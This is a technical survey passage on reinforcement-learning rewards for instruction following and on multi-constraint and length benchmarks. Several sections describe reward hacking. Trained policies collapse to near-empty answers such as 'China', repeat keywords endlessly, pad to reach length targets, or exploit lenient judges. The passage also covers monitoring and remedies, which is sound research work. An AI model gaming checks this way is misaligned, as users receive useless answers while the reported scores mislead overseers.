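Suppose Responses A, B and C to the sky request form one group. Their fraction scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 1, which GRPO turns into −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. Their all-or-nothing scores are 0, 0 and 1, which GRPO turns into the same three numbers. If C instead broke three of the five constraints, the fraction scores would be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and training would still push the policy away from C. The all-or-nothing scores would all be 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

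GRPO can reinforce only the kinds of responses that the policy already writes sometimes. *VerIF* tested whether two models ever wrote fully compliant responses to IFEval requests. The pass rate was more than 20% higher with 64 tries per request than with one. For many requests, then, training only has to make occasional successes more frequent.

### Rewards that use only programs

The simplest version skips the judge. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 29 new types of constraint with a checking program for each, and called the set IFTrain. They added constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to ordinary requests and trained with the reward

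$$R(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, w_i\, c_i(y)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the response answers the request.

Their main test used an 8-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that had already been trained with DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its score on IFEval's length constraints rose from 68.6 to 89.3. On IFBench, their own benchmark of 58 constraint types absent from the training data, its score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. But its AlpacaEval 2 score, which reflects overall answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also scored the model lower after this training than before it when judging the answers against the same requests without their constraints.

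Pyatkin and colleagues then compared GRPO with DPO on the same requests and checks. GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7, but their IFBench scores were close, at 30.6 and 29.3. Preference pairs are hard to build from long checklists, because each pair needs one response that meets every constraint. The five models that supplied responses met every constraint for only 6% to 26% of the requests, mostly the easy ones. GRPO can use any request, since it scores whatever the policy writes.

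The range of numbers in the training constraints also affects performance. When training requests set maximums of 20 to 40 sentences and test requests set maximums of 1 to 20, with similar mismatches in other constraints, the model did worse than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. A developer who trains on word limits should probably include limits ranging from the length of a caption to the length of an essay.

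### Adding a judge for the remaining constraints

*VerIF* covers the judged constraints as well. Its 22,000 training requests have an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need a judge. Programs return 1 if the response meets all the verifiable constraints and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scores all the judged constraints the same way in one pass, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Responses A and B would each earn 0.5, and C would earn 1.

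With this reward, the version of TÜLU 3 that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning improved from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval and from 63 to 72 on CFBench, which mixes both kinds of constraint. Training with the programs alone raised the IFEval score to 74.7 but lowered the CFBench score to 59.

*TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests but found no overall benefit from adding a judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 51.6 over five benchmarks before training. Training on verifiable constraints alone raised the average to 57.9, while training on both verifiable constraints and constraints judged by Qwen3-32B raised it to 57.3.

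The two experiments removed the judge in different ways, which may explain why their results conflict. The ablation in *VerIF* appears to have kept the judged constraints in the requests but left them out of the reward, so the policy could ignore most of what the user asked without losing reward. Zeng and colleagues trained on a subset of the data with only verifiable constraints. If this is the reason, a developer without a good judge should remove the judged constraints from the training requests as well as from the reward.

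The judge's mistakes also make it less useful as a reward. People agreed with 74.5% of Qwen3-32B's "met" verdicts when it checked several judged constraints at once, and with 83.5% when it checked them one at a time. For the programs that check verifiable constraints, the figure was 96%. A policy trained only on judged constraints earned higher rewards than one trained only on verifiable constraints, but its benchmark average was lower, at 55.2. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit the judge. That is plausible, but three of the five benchmarks contain only verifiable constraints, which the policy had not trained on, and on the two mixed benchmarks it was at most two points behind.

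Their solution, TinyJudge, replaces the large judge with three models of 0.6 billion parameters, one each for constraints on style, meaning and structure. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the labels for training them. The reward adds the share of verifiable constraints met to the share of judged ones:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{\text{program}}(y) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j^{\text{judge}}(y)$$

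For the sky request, which has three verifiable constraints and two judged ones, a missing question would lower the reward by 0.33 and a missing example would lower it by 0.5. Zeng and colleagues' policy averaged 61.5 over the five benchmarks, about four points better than with the large judge. Training took 8.1 hours, compared with 23.4 with the large judge and 6.9 with programs alone.

Some of the evidence for the small judges is weaker than it looks. Zeng and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy against labels from Gemini 3 Pro, the model that had trained them, which gave the judges an advantage over Qwen3-32B. The researchers also chose the three kinds of constraint partly by their results on CFBench, one of the five test benchmarks. The policy still improved on all five, and the time savings don't depend on either choice.

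The model being trained can generate the training data for its own judge. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a request with and without a constraint. They labeled the first answer as meeting the constraint and the second as violating it, then trained a small classifier on these labels. The reward is the average score over all constraints, where verifiable constraints score 0 or 1 and judged ones score the classifier's probability that the response meets them. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with this reward improved from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval. The classifier's rankings agreed less with people's than QwQ-32B's did (a Kendall's tau of 0.61 against 0.73), but it scored a group of responses in 0.3 seconds, while QwQ-32B took 35.7.

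### Long checklists by experts

Most training checklists come from programs or language models, but Surge AI, which sells training data, had experts write them for 1,000 requests, mostly for business writing, schedules and other planning. Each checklist has 10 to 40 criteria. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the fraction met.

After training on 90% of these requests, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria in the remaining 10%, up from 57.9%. It also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, a Meta benchmark of expert-written checklists, and 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations. Surge AI helped Meta build AdvancedIF, so that test is not fully independent. For comparison, Surge AI cites a gain of 6.7 points on AdvancedIF from Meta's own checklist training, which used about 14,000 requests in its reinforcement learning stage. The two results come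 from different models and training methods.

In one of Surge AI's examples, a user asks for answers of no more than three sentences and, eight turns later, for complete camera instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in each of four runs, while the trained model wrote three each time and still covered equipment, settings, composition and technique.

The table gives one comparison for each reward. The models and tests differ between rows, so the table shows whether each reward worked but not which is best.

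| Reward | Who checks the judged constraints | How the verdicts combine | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFTrain | nobody | weighted sum | IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| VerIF | QwQ-32B, all at once | average of two all-or-nothing verdicts | IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 |
| TinyJudge | three small models | sum of two shares | average of five benchmarks | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Classifier trained on the model's own answers | the classifier | average over constraints | IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 |
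| Expert checklists | LLM judge, one verdict per criterion | fraction score | held-out criteria | 57.9 | 73.4 |

### Partial credit and sparse rewards

An all-or-nothing reward is useless when full success is rare. Surge AI's requests have a median of 19 criteria. If the untrained model met each one independently with probability 0.579, it would meet all 19 about three times in 100,000 attempts, and almost every group of responses would receive only zeros. With partial credit, a response that meets 12 criteria scores higher than one that meets 10, and training can use that difference.

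In a separate set of tasks for AI agents, Surge AI replaced a pass/fail reward with one verdict per criterion. The share of tasks that gave any training signal rose from 16.8% to 82.7%.

Partial credit doesn't guarantee full compliance. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with a Llama model already trained on examples of compliant answers and rewarded it for its average score across all constraints. The share of responses that met every constraint rose from 4.5% to 6.5% on the hardest test requests but fell from 18.5% to 17% on the easiest.

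Another remedy for sparse rewards is to add constraints gradually. Ren and colleagues split each request with five constraints into five requests, the first with one constraint, the next with two, and so on. Without this step, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.7 on IFEval instead of 71.7, and rewards during training were lower. But the benefit may not come from the order, because the split also gives the policy nearly 13,600 requests, of which only about 2,600 have all five constraints. The policy trained without the split probably saw far fewer different requests. The group's later paper, *Instructions are all you need* (2025), reports the same comparison for the same model, so it doesn't settle the question.

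Two other results suggest that variety matters more than order. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on requests with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on requests with up to three, even though IFEval's requests have at most three. The AI company AI21 compared easy-to-hard training with a random mixture on a 32-billion-parameter model and found no difference, though its easy and hard requests overlapped a good deal and its reward already gave partial credit.

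### How a checker-only reward collapsed

AI21's main experiment is the clearest case of a policy gaming its constraint checks. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two sets of requests, IFTrain and their own LIFT-Train (unrelated to LIFT-DPO). On IFTrain, the reward was 1 if the response passed every program's check and 1/256 otherwise.

LIFT-Train consists of 34,258 requests to write a document on a topic, most of them with an outline. In the outlined requests, each constraint applies to a single section. One section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and describe the origins of the ice hockey world championships. Programs check the first two constraints, and an LLM judge checks the third. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward, and all other constraints count for 90%.

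Every ten steps, the researchers had both policies answer 200 held-out requests. With IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum by step 180, but the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, it was 18 words. Answers that scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words made up 28.5% of the total at step 180 and 38% at step 390. With LIFT-Train, that share remained 0%, and the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

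One IFTrain request was for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The trained model answered "China" and earned full marks. Another request was for the number of solutions to an equation, with quotation marks nested three deep. The model answered with a long string of numbers in quotation marks, rising to 427, and again earned full marks.

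The table shows benchmark scores at step 180.

| Benchmark | Who checks | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | programs | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | programs | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| AdvancedIF | LLM judge | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | programs and LLM judge | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

IFTrain gave the larger gains on IFEval and IFBench, but an answer like "China" would pass these benchmarks' checks as well as those in IFTrain's reward. Some of the 16-point gain on IFBench may therefore come from answers nobody would want. On the other two benchmarks, the differences are too small to show much. The loss of 1.8 points on AdvancedIF is surprisingly small for a model whose median answer had shrunk to 28.5 words. Perhaps the model wrote such short answers mostly to requests that resembled its training data.

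Goldstein and colleagues think the content requirements kept answers from collapsing in length. But the tasks also differ, since a request for a document with several sections calls for more words. The researchers therefore repeated the training with LIFT-Train requests that had no outline and stated their constraints much as IFTrain does, and answers again didn't collapse. This makes the explanation more likely, but the control doesn't address another difference between the rewards. LIFT-Train gives partial credit, while this version of IFTrain was all-or-nothing.

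They also say that an answer earns almost nothing if it meets the formatting constraints but isn't a meaningful document. Their formula seems to allow more than that. If half the constraints are verifiable, an answer to a request without an outline could get 0.5 from the programs alone. It would still score lower than any answer in its group that also covered the content, and that difference is probably enough to prevent the collapse.

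A policy could game the judge in this reward more subtly, by learning to write text that merely resembles the required content. Length checks would not detect this, and the judge might not either. Goldstein and colleagues tested the judge on 305 answers, 78 of which people had rejected. It approved 45 of those 78 when it saw only the relevant section, as in training, and 68 when it saw the full request and the whole document.

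### Maximums, minimums and targets

A model can easily satisfy a maximum length by writing almost nothing. For the sky request, the response "Why?" would pass every check done by a program, because it has fewer than 120 words, contains no bullet points and ends with a question mark. A judge could also reasonably pass it on audience, since a ten-year-old would understand it. It would fail only for lack of an everyday example, so its fraction score would be 0.8, the same as for Responses A and B.

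Short answers are also more likely to satisfy the many other constraints that forbid something, such as a particular letter or a repeated word, because each extra word is another chance to break the rule. If each word had a 0.5% chance of breaking one, a 114-word answer would pass 56% of the time and an 18-word answer 91% of the time. GRPO would therefore reinforce shorter answers even if the policy never discovered a trick like "Why?".

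Rewarding a model for meeting a minimum length can lead it to repeat itself. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a trained model had to solve a word problem about the price of flowers in at least 972 words and include several keywords. It repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem.

A model can game a reward for closeness to a target length by adding filler. Under Zhang and colleagues' target-length reward, a complete 70-word explanation would score 0.58 if the target were 120 words. Adding 50 words of padding would raise the score to 1, even if the padding added no information. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile Team, 2026) makes this argument against target lengths, but the team didn't test it by training a model on one. A target-length reward is worth this risk only if the user asked for an exact length.

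### Answers that grow to cover the checklist

The reward can also give the length limit too little weight. Suppose a request has ten content requirements and a word limit, and the reward is the fraction score. A response that stays within the limit and covers seven requirements earns 8/11, or 0.73. One that exceeds the limit and covers all ten earns 10/11, or 0.91. Training would teach the policy to exceed the limit, because the limit is only one item among eleven.

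There is little direct evidence that training on constraint checks makes final answers longer. Ren and colleagues plotted response length during training. For one of two models, length grew on every kind of task, most of all on instruction following. For the other, it rose and then fell. Both models reason before they answer, so the growth may be in the reasoning rather than the final answer. Surge AI looked for responses that exploited the judge's preference for long text. After reading samples from before and after training, it reported no systematic decline in quality, but it gave no figures for length.

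LIFT-Train can't settle the matter either, because its constraints don't include a word limit. The experiment shows that content requirements can stop answers from getting shorter, but not that a policy will cover the content while staying within a maximum length, as the sky request requires.

### Ways to prevent gaming

The most direct remedy is to check the content. For the sky request, the checklist could include the question "Does the response explain that air scatters blue light more than red?" Both "Why?" and an essay on melting ice would fail. The judge must tell an explanation from a mention, so each question needs to be tested before training. At Surge AI, whoever writes a question edits a response until the correct verdict changes, then confirms that the judge's verdict changes too.

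Scoring general quality with a reward model can also help. For responses that met at least some constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues added 1 to the reward if the quality score was above 7 and subtracted 0.5 if it wasn't. The trained model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 33.5 before training and well above the 21.3 with checks alone. But much of the gain on constraints disappeared, with scores of 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench, compared with 92.2 and 44.6 with checks alone.

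This bonus can outweigh a length limit. Suppose programs check three constraints of the sky request and each is worth a third of a point. Response A meets two of them and is well written, so it could earn 0.67 + 1 = 1.67. If the reward model scores C's plainer writing below 7, C earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, despite meeting all three. Giving the bonus only to responses that pass every check would prevent this. The threshold is also questionable, because a reward model's score of 7 may be high for one request and low for another.

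The order of the conditions matters when the reward includes length. The RecGPT-Mobile Team tested this while trying to shorten the reasoning a model writes before predicting a shopper's next search. The table shows four of the rewards they tried.

| Reward | Quality of the predicted search | Invalid outputs | Median reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 |
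| Quality minus a length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Length penalty only above a fixed budget, and only for good answers | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 |
| The same idea with a budget per request and a multiplied penalty | 78.6% | 1.6% | 14 |

The plain length penalty made the model stop reasoning and guess. Quality recovered when the penalty applied only to answers that had passed a quality check. The penalty also applied only above the budget, so the model gained nothing by going further below it. These results are for hidden reasoning on a narrow task, but the same reward design can also be used for answers.

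For a stated limit, the budget is the user's number. With the relative overrun $v(y)$ as defined for the checklist and a quality score $Q(y)$, the reward could be

$$R(y) = Q(y)\, e^{-\lambda v(y)}$$

"Why?" has a quality near 0, so its reward is near 0 however short it is. Responses B and C keep their full quality scores of 0.7 and 0.5, and being six words shorter doesn't raise B's reward. Response A has a quality of 0.9 and an overrun of 0.58, so its reward is 0.50 with $\lambda$ at 1, about the same as C's, and 0.28 with $\lambda$ at 2. If the limit is strict, a length gate is safer than any choice of $\lambda$.

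RecGPT-Mobile weakens its length penalty whenever the penalty would rank a clearly better answer below a worse one. That is sensible when brevity only saves computing time, but this feature should not carry over to limits set by the user. In that case, a better answer that exceeds the limit should rank below a worse one that meets it.

### What to monitor during training

The reward itself is a poor guide, because it rises during gaming as well as during real improvement. These measurements, taken on held-out requests every few steps, are more useful:

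- **Median length.** For requests with a word limit, the developer should divide each answer's length by its limit. A median that falls from 90% of the allowance to 15% is a warning, even though every answer complies. A median that climbs past 100% while the reward rises suggests that the policy is trading the limit for other items.
- **The share of very short answers with high scores.** In the AI21 experiment, this was the share under 30 words that scored at least 0.8. The cutoff should depend on the request, since 25 words may be a perfectly good answer to a simple question.
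- **Scores on constraints that the training data doesn't contain.** Some of these must need a judge. The collapsing model gained 16 points on IFBench, where programs do all the checking, so a test of that kind alone would have been reassuring.
- **Quality with the constraints removed from the request.** An independent judge can score how well the answer does the task itself, as GPT-4.1 did for Pyatkin and colleagues.

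A developer should also read some of the shortest and the highest-scoring answers, and keep reading them after the first good results. Early in the run with the plain length penalty, the RecGPT-Mobile model reached 72.8% quality with a median of six reasoning tokens, which looked like a success. By the end, quality had fallen to 64.8%. The model's searches still read naturally and scored higher for expression than those of the model trained on quality alone, but they no longer matched what the shopper had been doing.

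## Testing the trained model on several constraints at once

Monitoring during training can reveal that a policy has started to game its checks. To compare the finished model with its predecessor or a competitor's model, a developer needs a benchmark that none of them was trained on. Frontier models score close to 100% on some instruction-following benchmarks and below 50% on others, so a score means little unless you know what the test contains.

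### Choosing a benchmark

The sky request is a single message with five constraints that all apply to the whole response. A benchmark with two formatting rules per request would not test the judged constraints or the difficulty of meeting five constraints together. One that spreads its constraints over a conversation would also test whether the model keeps track of earlier messages.

IFEval, from 2023, is still the most familiar test. Each of its 541 requests has one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types. Programs check every constraint, which makes the test cheap and repeatable. But *ComplexIF* reports that frontier models now score near the maximum, so IFEval is no longer useful for ranking them.

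Three benchmarks from 2024 have more demanding requests, and all of them rely at least partly on an LLM judge. FollowBench adds constraints to a request one at a time, up to five, to find the level at which a model starts to fail. InFoBench splits 500 requests into 2,250 requirements, each phrased as a yes/no question. According to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, GPT-4 met about 89% of these requirements, and models in general did worst on numbers and wording. ComplexBench has 1,150 human-written requests in which constraints apply side by side, form a chain of steps, or hold only under a condition.

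In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues went back to using programs to grade responses with IFBench. They had found that models overfit to the types of constraint in IFEval, so they wrote new types. The benchmarks of 2026 add longer conversations, more constraints, or constraints that apply to only part of a document.

| Benchmark | Constraints per request | Who checks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (2023) | 1–3 | programs | repeatable verdicts |
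| FollowBench (2024) | 1–5 | programs and GPT-4 | one more constraint at each level |
| InFoBench (2024) | 4.5 on average | LLM judge | content requirements |
| ComplexBench (2024) | about 4 | programs and GPT-4 | chains and conditions |
| IFBench (2025) | 1–2 | programs | unfamiliar types of constraint |
| ComplexIF (2026) | 1–3 verifiable, or 1–20 mostly judged | programs, or programs and LLM judges | conversations |
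| Constraint Saturation Evaluation (2026) | 1–12 | programs | a steadily rising count |
| LIFT-Bench (2026) | up to 80 | programs and LLM judge | constraints on single sections |

ComplexBench is probably the closest match for requests like the one about the sky. ComplexIF would be more useful to a chatbot developer, and LIFT-Bench to the developer of a tool for drafting reports. Length is only one of many constraint types in all three, so a developer who cares about word limits needs a separate test for them.

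### What each added constraint costs

*ComplexIF*, published in November 2026, tests whether a model's last reply in a conversation meets everything the user has asked for so far. To build a task, an LLM strips an existing request down to its topic, and another LLM writes the user's side of a conversation of four to ten messages about that topic. The researchers then add one to three of IFBench's constraints to those messages, and a program confirms that the new wording kept every number and quoted phrase.

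A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, then writes the last reply eight times. The researchers keep the task only if at least one of these replies meets every constraint, so no task is impossible. This leaves 1,245 tasks in the verifiable part of the benchmark. A second part has 1,471 tasks with mostly judged constraints, such as staying in character or admitting the limits of one's knowledge.

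The table shows results from the verifiable part. The averages cover 14 models, and the bottom rows show the best model overall and the best one from Anthropic.

| | One constraint | Two | Three | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, every constraint met | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |
| Average, share of constraints met | 33.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, every constraint met | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
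| Claude Opus 4.6, every constraint met | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |

The all-or-nothing score falls with each added constraint, while the share of constraints met hardly changes. The score therefore falls because models have more chances to miss a constraint, not because they get worse at each one. With three constraints, most models keep about a third of their single-constraint score, whether they start at 16% or 41%. The two Gemini models keep about half.

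The flat second row is weaker evidence than it looks because the tasks include only those a strong model can solve. Three constraints that are hard to satisfy together would fail that filter, so the remaining combinations are probably made of easier constraints. This would explain why the share of constraints met is higher at two constraints than at one. The filter could also mask a real decline.

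IFBench's constraints are deliberately unusual, so the best model's 48.4% doesn't mean it would fail half of ordinary requests. One constraint requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models failed it in all 369 attempts. Another task required every sentence of a poem to begin with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 failed it by ending a sentence with "sea" and beginning the next with "Sea-light". On the mostly judged constraints, models met 90.6% of the individual items. But a task has about seven items on average, so the share of tasks with every item met ranged from only 53.0% to 76.5% across models.

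Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten messages, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. This may not hold for much longer conversations, since another benchmark, SEQUOR, found that accuracy falls over 50 turns.

The researchers also tested the formula $q^k$, which assumes that constraints fail independently. Every model did better than the formula predicts, by 3.0 points on average with two constraints and 6.0 points with three. Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3% of the constraints in the three-constraint tasks, so the formula predicts a pass rate of 0.423³, or 7.6%, but the model passed 15.3% of those tasks. Failures cluster because some tasks are hard in every respect. In the set used for this analysis, all 14 models failed the same 36% of the tasks and solved the same 3.9%. The formula gives the right general shape, but its predictions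 are too low when requests vary a lot in difficulty.

### Reasoning and the choice of judge

Letting a model reason before it answers helps more than making it larger. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B passed 37.6% of verifiable tasks, up from 22.3%, and the 9B version passed 28.0%, up from 16.0%. Increasing the model size from 4B to 27B without reasoning added about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened the average output from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

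This affects how to read the main ranking, because the researchers ran the proprietary models with reasoning on and almost all the open models with it off. With reasoning, the open Qwen3.5 27B would have come second, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash (36.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (31.5%). A comparison of models should match their reasoning settings or state them.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B each scored the same responses on the judged constraints. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge averaged 7.1 points across models and reached 8.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by only 1.8 points on the average of the three judges. A developer who switched judges between two versions of a model could therefore report a large gain or loss even if the model's performance had not changed.

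The ranking of the models barely depended on the judge, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The judges' disagreements about single items largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but not in a training reward, which uses a single verdict on a single response.

In this part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and their checklists, produced the responses for the solvability filter, served as a judge, and finished first. It scored its own responses and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 about eight points higher than the other two judges did. For the other twelve models, the difference was two to seven points. The researchers looked for self-preference only in GPT-OSS 120B and found no clear sign of it. All three judges ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 1.6 points with GPT-5.5 as judge, and the filter had kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.6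 could solve.

### Is there a phase transition?

ComplexIF stops at three verifiable constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, from August 2026, goes up to twelve with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE). CSE has 36 types of constraint, all checkable by a program, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of sentences, or including a table. Software draws sets of constraints at random, rejects those that contradict themselves, and adds each remaining set to a request for a short text. It rejects about 32% of sets with four constraints and about 98% of sets with twelve. Fifteen models answered 4,527 of these requests.

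With one constraint, models succeeded 70.7% of the time. With eight, they met 40.7% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight in 5.7% of responses. With eleven, success was below 2%. The study calls this a phase transition and concludes that instruction following stops being reliable beyond five or six constraints.

The term suggests a sudden change at a critical point, as when water freezes. The study's own fitted curve for meeting every constraint has no such point:

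$$P(k) = e^{-0.376k} + 0.003$$

This gives 69% at one constraint, 47% at two, 33% at three, 16% at five and 5% at eight. Each added constraint leaves about 69% of the previous success rate, and the largest drop in percentage points comes at the second constraint, not the sixth. The ComplexIF average also falls steadily, from 33.4% to 20.5% and then to 12.5%, so each step leaves about 61%. Because both declines are steady, "phase transition" is the wrong name for them. The study attributes the decline to multiplication alone.

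The limit of five or six constraints is based on a 50% threshold. GPT-5.5 first fell below 50% at seven constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer. Where a model falls below 50% depends on how reliably it meets each constraint. If failures were independent, a model that met each constraint 70% of the time would fall below 50% at two constraints, and one that met each 98% of the time would do so at 35. The limit would therefore be much higher for easy constraints like "no bullet points" than for the puzzles in CSE.

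CSE differs from ComplexIF in that the share of individual constraints met falls by about 8% of its value with each added constraint. Some of this drop may be a real effect of load, especially when eight rules must all be met in a short text, but part of it comes from the test conditions. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its output limit rose from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, because its reasoning had been using up the space for the answer. In a later experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 88% of its per-constraint success with each added constraint instead of 73%, apparently for the same reason. Also, about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable requests were refusals.

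The study reports that failures are nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. The strongest correlations arise when one mistake breaks two constraints. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both the sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter. Small correlations still add up over eight constraints, where applying $q^k$ to each model's own rate predicts an average success of about 1.5%, but the actual average is 5.7%. As in ComplexIF, models do better than the formula predicts because successes cluster in the easier requests.

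CSE uses only programs for checking, so it has the same weakness as a checker-only reward. When a constraint required a code block, 82.4% of the passing responses contained an empty one.

### One section or the whole response

The number of constraints isn't the only thing that makes a request hard. LIFT-Bench, the test that accompanies the training set LIFT-Train, separates the number of constraints from how much of the response each one covers. In its structured tasks, as in LIFT-Train, each constraint applies to one section of an outlined document, while in its flat tasks every constraint applies to the whole response. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, with eight responses to each of 784 requests. The scores are weighted shares of constraints met, so a response can get partial credit.

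| Model | Constraints on one section | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Flat tasks have far fewer constraints than structured ones, yet the strong models do much worse on them. Even among tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models compared scored significantly lower on the flat ones. Among the nine main models, GPT-5.5 ranks first on structured tasks and fifth on flat ones.

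A plausible reason is that a rule for the whole response can be broken anywhere in it, whereas a rule for one section applies to only a few paragraphs. Some of the gap could come from presentation, since the structured prompts list their constraints as bullets under each section and the flat prompts put them in running prose. The structured score also includes 10% for reproducing the outline, but even a perfect mark there would raise a content score of 0.71 only to 0.74. The judge's mistakes probably narrow the gap, because it wrongly approves more answers when it has to search a whole document, which would inflate the flat scores.

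Constraints elsewhere in the document also lower scores more for weaker models. When the researchers held the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more to other sections, that section's score fell with each step up in density, by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

A total word limit always applies to the whole response, so a developer who tests only sectioned documents could overestimate how well a model will handle a request like the one about the sky.

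### Testing length alone

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested only length. It combined 360 prompts in English and Chinese with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese) and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 requests.

Their first measure, Length Deviation, is the relative miss:

$$LD = \frac{\text{len}(y) - L}{L}$$

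It is positive for a response that is too long and negative for one that is too short. Averaging it can mislead, because a response 50% over the target and another 50% under it average to zero. The second measure, the Length Score, prevents this by turning each miss into a number between 0 and 100. For "equal to" instructions it is

$$LS = \begin{cases} 100\, e^{5\,LD} & \text{if } LD < 0 \\ 100\, e^{-2\,LD} & \text{if } LD \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

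If the user had asked for exactly 120 words, the three responses to the sky request would score as follows, with a 128-word response added for comparison.

| Response | Words | Length Deviation | Length Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | +0.58 | 31 |
| B | 112 | −0.07 | 72 |
| C | 118 | −0.02 | 92 |
| Slightly too long | 128 | +0.07 | 88 |

Response B and the 128-word response both miss the target by eight words, but B loses more because the formula penalizes short texts more heavily. The researchers chose this because a reader can delete surplus words but can't easily supply missing ones. This formula applies only to exact targets, and the benchmark uses different ones for "at most" and "at least".

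As of 2025, exact lengths were hard for nearly every model. Of 26 models, 23 had an average Length Score below 60, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, had 75.4. Results depended heavily on the target:

| Target | Results for "equal to" instructions |
|---|---|
| Up to 128 words | o3-mini above 80, Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70, 8 of 26 models below 60 |
| 256 to 2,048 words | o3-mini above 70, Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 81 to 37 |
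| 4,096 words or more | no model consistently above 40 |

For "at most" instructions, 19 models averaged above 90. That average is a poor guide to performance on a limit like 120 words, because it includes limits of 4,096 and 8,192 words, which almost any response would meet. Scores for limits of the size that users actually set are more useful to a developer. The test also predates the 2026 models, which keep within short ranges much more reliably.

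Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to report the length of its own response. Models tended to overshoot short targets while underestimating their word counts, and to undershoot long targets while overestimating them. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested length even when its response was a different length.

### Revising with an exact word count

Since models misjudge the length of their own responses, a developer might have a program count the words and give the model the count before it tries again. Retrying without the count brings limited gains. In the CSE experiments, asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. A round of self-correction, or five attempts at the same request, raised the number of constraints models could handle by one or two. The five attempts brought only about two-fifths of the gain expected from independent attempts,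 because models tended to repeat the same failure.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* tested 19 models on writing texts with an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, that included three to five required phrases. After each failed draft, a program reported the current word count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times. The table shows the share of 480 tasks solved by each point in this process.

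| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 41.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
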